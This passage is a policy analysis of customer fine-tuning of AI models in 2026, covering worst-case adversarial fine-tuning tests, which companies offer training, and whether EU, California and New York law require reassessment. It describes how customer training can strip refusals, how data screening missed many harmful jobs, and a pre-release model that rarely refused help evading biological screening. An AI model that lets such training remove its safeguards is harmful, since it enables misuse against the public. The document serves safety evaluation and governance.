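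Providers can't rely on data screening either, since the automated auditor that Egler and colleagues tested missed more than four in ten harmful fine-tuning jobs. They also can't yet build a model that resists harmful training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that earlier protections struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of such training. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data holds up better, but the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that in protein models even this is "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

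A provider could reasonably run a smaller version of OpenAI's test, but it shouldn't skip the test unless the model is far below the threshold. The provider's testers would start from the reduced-refusal variant and train it as far as the service's limits and data screening allow. They would give the finished model good tools, compare it with the untrained model using the same tools, and check whether scores were still rising when training stopped. They could also hide an ability in a copy of the model and see whether their methods recover it. If the result came close to the threshold, the provider would need to run a test closer to OpenAI's full version or set tighter limits on the service.

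### Worst-case tests of newer models

Some developers and evaluators now treat such tests as a normal part of releasing weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. It also recommends that developers consider the full range of versions others might make, including by compressing the model, editing its weights or merging it with another.

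The clearest new example is Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Wallace and colleagues had warned against using this relative standard alone, and the company accepts that such a finding is "important but not sufficient".

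Thinking Machines Lab also lets customers fine-tune Inkling on the company's machines. A sound worst-case study of an open model also covers this hosted service, because customers can do little there that someone with the weights couldn't do elsewhere. The company describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between prompting and open weights, with more room for misuse than prompting but less risk than releasing the weights.

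Closed models don't get this benefit, and the recent tests of OpenAI's models are narrower in scope. *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber's abilities separately before launch and rated the model High but not Critical. OpenAI was reassessing one specialised model that it had made itself, not searching for the most dangerous version a customer could make.

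SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a version with no biological safeguards. Testing that version measures S well but leaves out any skill that further training might add. SecureBio also found that an early version, tested without the separate classifiers that check for biological misuse, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. Earlier models had refused more often under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the complete product would have missed the weakness in the model's own refusals, which are the part of the safeguards that a customer's training can change.

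## Who offers fine-tuning in 2026, and what they say they test

OpenAI is closing the service on which customers trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list for developers of what it is retiring and when, gives all but the last of these dates, which OpenAI added in October 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start a job |
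| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start one |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo stop working |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start a job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions stop working |

A tuned model runs for as long as its base model does. In its notices, OpenAI promises access until the base model is "deprecated". The company otherwise uses that word for the day it announces a retirement, but the dates show that tuned versions keep working until the shutdown. Even so, a version of GPT-4.1 trained in the first days of January will last little more than a week. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that customers will have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on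 after 14 January. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers can't train it.

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) ended earlier. On 22 April 2026, two weeks before it announced the end of the whole service, OpenAI announced that it would retire o4-mini and its tuned versions. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that the October shutdown went ahead, naming old versions of GPT-4 and o1 from the same list. Since o4-mini was the only model OpenAI opened to RFT on this platform, the method was available there for about 17 months.

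The timetable covers "self-serve" fine-tuning, in which customers start jobs themselves. It leaves open whether OpenAI will still train models for selected clients under separate agreements. OpenAI also tells developers that some may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it doesn't specify whether this includes fine-tuned versions.

Each step has reduced the risk from customer training on OpenAI's own machines. Since May, an attacker has been unable to train a harmful model from a new account, and since July an attacker has had to go through an organisation that was already using a tuned model. From January, U, the largest gain from permitted training, will be zero for models available only through OpenAI's ordinary service. But some of the demand will move elsewhere, including to open-weight models that customers train on their own machines,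 where no provider screens the data.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes OpenAI's email to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same passage.

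Safety isn't among these reasons, and the update that OpenAI added to its GPT-4o fine-tuning announcement on 8 May gives no reason. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless "safety or compliance concerns" require it to move faster. It gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI didn't explain the shorter notice, so we can't infer a safety concern from it.

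Others have offered their own explanations. In a forum thread called *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. Sawers reports that Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is "too expensive, risky and time consuming" for vendors as well as users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI, argued that the market had split between a few companies with their own machine-learning teams, which are training models more than ever, and most developers, who have moved their effort into prompts, tools and tests.

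If Voss is right, the customers still interested in training are the ones most able to get large gains from it. An estimate of U based on typical customers of the old service would then be too low for the remaining services.

### GPT-5 through Microsoft

OpenAI seems never to have opened GPT-5 to training on its self-serve platform. After OpenAI announced the closure, a customer in the same thread listed only GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for RFT. Sawers reports that OpenAI won't add models while it winds the service down.

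Customers could train GPT-5 through Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform that offers models from several developers. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Microsoft described the smallest version, GPT-5 nano, as "the ideal target for fine‑tuning". In May 2026, Microsoft's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) instead listed the full GPT-5, in a private preview, and no later OpenAI model. RFT for GPT-5 became generally available to approved customers later that month, according to Microsoft (2026).

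In the month when OpenAI stopped admitting new customers to fine-tuning, Microsoft widened access to an OpenAI model more capable than any on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Microsoft had also expanded the older service in April, letting customers train o4-mini from 13 of its cloud regions at lower prices. It advised them to start with o4-mini and "graduate to larger models" once their grader and training worked (Microsoft, 2026).

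Whether to reassess a model when opening it to fine-tuning is a more pressing question for GPT-5 than it was for GPT-4o or o4-mini. OpenAI has treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry since its release, so tuned versions would need a new Safeguards Report even if the training made them no more capable.

Microsoft's approval requirement could be one of the safeguards in that report. Its value depends on what Microsoft checks, which the announcement doesn't explain. In the announcement, Microsoft promises customers stronger compliance guarantees and production-grade support, but describes no test of tuned GPT-5 for dangerous abilities. Microsoft's published guide to its safety checks on tuned models doesn't mention GPT-5 or o4-mini, though Microsoft may well check those models too.

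Microsoft automatically pauses an RFT job once it has cost $5,000, but the customer can resume it and then spend without limit. The pause protects customers from unexpected bills more than it hinders a determined attacker. Microsoft has also offered a private preview of RFT in which a reasoning model learns to use the customer's own tools. The original service for o4-mini lacked this feature, which was one reason to think that a hosted model needed lighter testing than one with released weights.

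### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft now sells training on its own MAI models. It announced a private preview in June, which customers join through Microsoft's engineers (*Frontier Tuning*, 2026). The service applies reinforcement learning to a company's data and working practices, inside what Microsoft calls the customer's "compliance boundary".

Microsoft's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* gives early results. Optimizely, which makes software for testing websites, tuned a MAI model to write code for its experiments and raised the model's score on a benchmark from 66.1 to 83.6. AT&T reports that its tuned version of MAI Code 2 Flash, a programming model, beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network while costing one-fiftieth as much. Woven by Toyota trained MAI Code 2 Flash on its past corrections to car software. In 44% of the cases it examined where leading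 models' fixes had needed human rework, the tuned model produced a fix that was ready to use.

These are advertised successes on narrow commercial tasks, and of the three, only Optimizely's result gives scores from before and after training, a gain of 17.5 points. They suggest that the explanation in OpenAI's email was incomplete, since some companies find a small tuned model much cheaper than prompting a large one. AT&T's model also overtook a leading one on the task it was trained for, which weakens the argument that a model well behind the frontier must stay behind it after customers train it.

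Microsoft's page gives no results from safety tests on tuned MAI models.

Microsoft went further in November with a plan to license the weights of its MAI models to businesses, Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*. Businesses may run the models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft is offering the licences first to clients of its Frontier Company consulting business.

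This arrangement falls between a hosted service and an open release. Because the model stays on Azure, Microsoft should be able to cut off a customer, which it couldn't do with published weights. But if licensees can train with their own methods and code, Microsoft can't assume that the methods it offers limit U, or that it screens the data for every job. It would need to test these models much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, unless the licence terms restrict training and Microsoft can enforce them.

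### The other services

Sawers reports that in May 2026 businesses could still tune Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock. Customers can also tune Amazon's own Nova models. Thinking Machines Lab runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker.

The table shows who developed each model and who runs the training. The entries for OpenAI's models at Microsoft follow the list Microsoft published in spring 2026. "Preference" training uses pairs of answers, with the better one marked.

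| Model | Developer | Who runs the training | Method | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Supervised, preference | Existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Microsoft | Supervised, preference | Generally available |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | Microsoft | Reinforcement | Generally available |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Microsoft | Reinforcement | Approved customers |
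| MAI models | Microsoft | Microsoft | Reinforcement | Private preview from June 2026 |
| Gemini | Google | Google | Managed fine-tuning | Business customers |
| Claude | Anthropic | Amazon | Managed fine-tuning | Business customers |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | Thinking Machines Lab | Fine-tuning | Customers of the service; anyone can also download the weights |

Of these developers, Thinking Machines Lab has published the test that bears most directly on customers' versions, its worst-case fine-tuning study of Inkling.

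The evidence about Google is older and less favourable. Bowen and colleagues criticised Google for publishing tests of only the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Their criticism doesn't show how Google tests the models it sells now.

Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 already included some fine-tuning. Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon let customers fine-tune starting in 2024, was the smallest model in that family. If the largest Claude 3 model stayed below a threshold after some fine-tuning, the smallest was probably well below it.

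Other developers have also tended to let customers train small or older models, but not their best ones. The clear exception is GPT-5, which Microsoft lets customers train. Small or older models leave a wider margin below the threshold, so a developer could argue for keeping an old assessment.

### Who would carry out a reassessment

When Google opens a Gemini model to tuning, the company that tested the model also sets the terms of the training. The same is true of Microsoft's MAI models and Amazon's Nova. With GPT-5 at Microsoft, or Claude at Amazon, the work is split between two companies, and neither has everything that a reassessment needs. For GPT-5, the split looks like this:

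| What a reassessment needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| A version of the model that rarely refuses | OpenAI |
| The dangerous-capability tests, expert scores and threshold | OpenAI |
| Control over training methods, graders, tools and spending | Microsoft |
| Records of what customers' training achieved | Microsoft, though its documented safety checks keep only a pass or fail |
| The power to reject a job or withdraw a tuned model | Microsoft |

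OpenAI's framework lists "enabling finetuning" as a change that may call for a new assessment, but it doesn't specify who must enable it. The sensible reading is that the clause also applies when another company, such as Microsoft, offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, because a customer's version is equally dangerous wherever it was trained. But OpenAI can act on the clause only if it knows what Microsoft is about to offer.

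Suppose OpenAI has tested a version of a model trained to refuse less, and it scores 41 against a threshold of 60. OpenAI's own customers can use only supervised fine-tuning, which adds at most 12 points, so the score stays below the threshold at 53 and the assessment remains valid. A cloud provider then offers reinforcement fine-tuning with tools on the same model, which can add 22 points. That brings the score to 63, so the assessment is no longer valid, even though OpenAI has changed neither the model nor its own service.

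For a model that several companies offer, U is therefore the largest gain available from any of them:

U = max(U₁, U₂, …)

where each term is the largest gain that one provider's terms permit. OpenAI's decision to close its own service doesn't lower U for GPT-5 as long as Microsoft keeps training it. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 from its own service on 11 December 2026, but that date doesn't settle how long Microsoft will run the model.

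The developer is better placed than the cloud provider to run the dangerous-capability tests. The provider would have to build its own tests and obtain a version of the model without refusals, which the developer has good reason to guard closely. If the developer runs the tests, the cloud provider would have to tell it before adding a training method or admitting a wider group of customers, and share how much tuning typically raises scores. It would also have to show that its screening and monitoring work on tuned versions, because it runs them. The companies may already have agreed to something like this in private contracts.

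Cloud providers can do some assessment themselves. When Microsoft added xAI's Grok 4.3 to the models it sells, it warned customers of "higher safety and jailbreak risk" than with some other models and advised them to run their own evaluations. A higher jailbreak risk means that users can more easily talk the model out of its safeguards. Customers' evaluations can't replace a reassessment, because the customer may be the person the assessment is meant to guard against, though the advice is reasonable for a business choosing a chatbot.

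Microsoft also lets customers tune Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Since the weights are public, hosting the training adds little to what a skilled attacker could already do. But it makes training easier for people who lack the hardware or expertise, and Microsoft is the only company that can measure how much easier.

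## What European and American law requires when a model is opened to fine-tuning

The EU, California and New York have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. None of these laws requires a new assessment simply because a developer opens a model to fine-tuning. The EU's rules come closest, because under them the need for a new assessment depends on whether the developer's reasons for considering the model safe still hold. Under California's law, it depends on whether the model is new or substantially modified, and a model with unchanged weights is probably neither. New York's law largely copies California's.

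### Providers' duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops a model and puts it on the market its provider. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In the Commission's view, these duties last for the model's whole life and cover any further training the provider does after release.

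These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. These models include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all of which OpenAI will have withdrawn from its own service by then. GPT-5 came out a few days after the duties began, so it does not get the extra time. When Microsoft opened it to reinforcement fine-tuning in May 2026, the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

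The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, whose chapter on the most capable models is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among the signatories, but not Thinking Machines Lab. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the Commission, including about changes it makes to its models.

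### When a Model Report must be updated

Under the Code, before releasing a model, a provider prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. In the report, the provider explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

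- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies) or affordances (such as its access to tools) have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training.
- People use the model in a materially different way, or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident has occurred.

An update requires a full risk assessment, although the provider can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

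The Code also requires lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" between full assessments. The provider chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute or "user access", among other things. Opening fine-tuning changes user access, so a provider that included user access in its definition would have to run some tests. But a provider could define its trigger points by time and compute alone, and then opening fine-tuning might not trigger any tests.

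### Whether opening fine-tuning counts

A provider could argue that opening fine-tuning does not change the model, because its weights stay the same and customers are responsible for any later training.

The Code's glossary weakens this argument because it counts versions "fine-tuned for different purposes" as versions of the same model and does not specify who must have done the fine-tuning. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk.

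A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines says the Commission would decide case by case whether the provider or somebody else has modified a model. An important factor "may be" who controls the weights, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API". (An API is the interface through which customers' software reaches a hosted model.) OpenAI holds the weights and runs the training on its own service. If that makes OpenAI the modifier, every customer-tuned model is a later stage of OpenAI's own model, and every customer's training job is further post-training. However, the footnote is tentative, and the customer still chooses the data. The footnote is even harder to apply to GPT-5 at Microsoft, where two companies share control.

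The best argument for an update applies no matter who modifies the model. The Code lists release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of risk. It also requires safeguards to withstand pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks", taking into account how the provider releases the model. If a provider has told the AI Office that a dangerous model is acceptable because it refuses harmful requests, letting customers train the model undermines that justification, even before any customer does so.

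For the two invented models discussed earlier, the Code would therefore lead to much the same result as OpenAI's voluntary clause on enabling fine-tuning. It would probably require no update for the model that scores 15 against a threshold of 60, but it would require one for the model that scores 70 and relies on refusals.

The Code is less clear about when a provider must finish the update. If the trigger is a "deliberate change to a model" that the provider puts on the market, it must finish before launch. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. A provider that regarded fine-tuning as a change in access rather than to the model could claim the right to launch first and reassess later. The claim would be weak, because the Code separately forbids a provider to make a model available unless it has found the risks acceptable, and signatories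 are supposed to interpret every measure in light of its purpose.

A provider can avoid the problem by naming customer fine-tuning in its Model Report as a condition that would invalidate the justification. Mowshowitz proposed much the same for OpenAI's framework. Outsiders might never see the condition, though, because the Code requires providers to publish at most a summary of the report.

### What a new assessment would have to include

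The Code requires testers to at least match what the relevant "misuse actors" could do to bring out a model's abilities, and it lists fine-tuning as one of the methods. So once a service lets an attacker train the model, the tests should include training. The Code is clearer on this point than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Providers must also define "measurable" risk levels and leave a safety margin for later improvements in capability, capabilities that tests missed, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but in terms of S + U < T, a provider has to explain to the AI Office where T lies and how much room it has left for U. OpenAI declined to give METR its thresholds for biology and chemistry. The AI Office should receive such details, because providers may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it.

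The Code says evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it, and suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. They should also get technical access where appropriate, such as access to the model's internal activity. The Code usually requires independent outside evaluators too, but it doesn't mention permission to fine-tune among the kinds of access they should have. An outside team that could only prompt the model would measure S and learn little about U.

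A provider can skip outside evaluation and the regular six-month update for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must be one whose risks the provider has already found acceptable, or one that was on the market before the Code came out. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no materially different risk scenario, and no known difference in abilities, affordances or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

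A model opened to fine-tuning should not qualify just because it scores the same as it did before it was opened. The scores would be identical because the weights are identical, but a customer training away the refusals is a new scenario, and weaker safeguards are a relevant difference between the two models.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer that modifies a model can also become a provider, with its own duties. The Commission treats the customer as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

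To estimate the computation C, the guidelines give a formula for some common language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training. Suppose a model has 200 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations

and a third of that is 6 × 10²⁴. A customer with a large file of 10 million tokens, which the service goes through three times, uses

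6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁷) = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations

This is about 1/170,000 of the level at which the customer would become a provider. To reach that level, the customer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would have cost $125 million at OpenAI's launch price for GPT-4o. A project like Genie would reach a thousandth of that level if it used 5 billion tokens.

A reinforcement job generates the answers it scores, and the Commission would probably count that computation too. A job that made ten passes through 300 prompts, with 16 answers of 5,000 tokens to each prompt on every pass, would generate 240 million tokens. The computation would still be less than a ten-thousandth of the level.

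Customers of closed models usually don't know how much computation the original training took. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission sets the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk, which is still far more than customers' fine-tuning would use. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider.

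Like the rule about doubled compute in OpenAI's 2023 framework, the one-third rule can miss small fine-tuning jobs that greatly change a model's risk. But the rule is only "indicative" under the guidelines, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous job as a significant change. The Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how large modifications would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which include nearly all commercial fine-tuning.

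Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that the one-third rule applies only to other companies. Training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, however much computation it uses. The provider's continuing duties therefore apply even when its own fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold.

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

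### California's test of a substantially modified model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

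The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Opening a model to fine-tuning therefore counts as deployment. But a developer must publish a report only if the model is new or substantially modified, so opening an already released model with the same weights probably doesn't require a new report.

The act's wording can be read to treat each customer-tuned model as a modified version that the developer deploys by giving the customer access, at least if the changes are large. But developers would then have to publish reports on a great many private models, which the legislature probably didn't want. When a developer releases a model and opens it to fine-tuning on the same day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, a report is due because the model is new, but the act doesn't specify that the risk assessment must cover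 fine-tuned versions.

Fine-tuning also affects whether the act covers a model at all. The act counts the computation used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies". If a developer spends 9.8 × 10²⁵ calculations on a model and later adds 3 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, which passes the 10²⁶ limit and makes the model a frontier model. The customer's job from the earlier example would add less than a two-millionth of that limit, even if a court counted it as the developer's own training. The customer wouldn't become a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on how much computation the customer has used or intends to use.

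The act doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The developer must comply with its framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties if it doesn't. A developer that chose to list customer fine-tuning in its framework as a reason to reassess a model's risks would therefore be legally required to do that reassessment.

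### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027, five days before OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the first version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026.

New York's act seems to add nothing to California's on fine-tuning. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same duties to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model and to explain when a modification counts as substantial. The differences that Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) identifies concern incident response, disclosure of ownership, penalties and oversight.

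According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules under the act. The department might use them to clarify whether opening fine-tuning requires a new report.

### OpenAI's interpretation

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is both the framework California requires and the public summary of the one OpenAI must have under the EU's Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework's clause on enabling fine-tuning therefore still applies as company policy, but the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't repeat it.

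OpenAI follows the Code's structure, but its wording is often looser:

| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the model that call for an update | Material changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances | Gives the example of a material change in capabilities through further post-training |
| Deadline for a deliberate change | Before the change reaches the market | None stated |
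| Six-month review | Send an updated report, unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception when nothing has changed | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Lighter tests | Required at trigger points, which may depend on user access | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model |

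None of OpenAI's examples mentions fine-tuning by customers, but some could cover it. OpenAI would update a report if the model's use materially increased risk, and it might run lighter tests if it had reason to believe that a model's "risk profile" had materially changed. In either case, someone at OpenAI would first have to recognise that opening fine-tuning has one of these effects.

OpenAI's wider exception could matter in practice. Suppose OpenAI opened one of its most capable models to fine-tuning two months after its last Model Report. At the six-month review, the base model's capabilities would be unchanged, so OpenAI could decide under its own wording that no update was necessary. Under the Code, it would also have to consider whether the model's propensities or affordances had changed, and customers' ability to train away refusals is a good reason to think they would have.

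OpenAI signed the Code, and looser wording in a public summary doesn't reduce its commitments. The full framework, which goes to the AI Office, may well be more specific and could list fine-tuning as a trigger point.

A gap in what OpenAI wrote for California is harder to explain. OpenAI has to explain in its public framework how it decides when a model is substantially modified, but the framework gives no test for this. Its account of material changes expressly covers only models subject to the EU's Act. OpenAI has promised to assess the framework at least every 12 months from the date California's act took effect, so an assessment is due by 1 January 2027.
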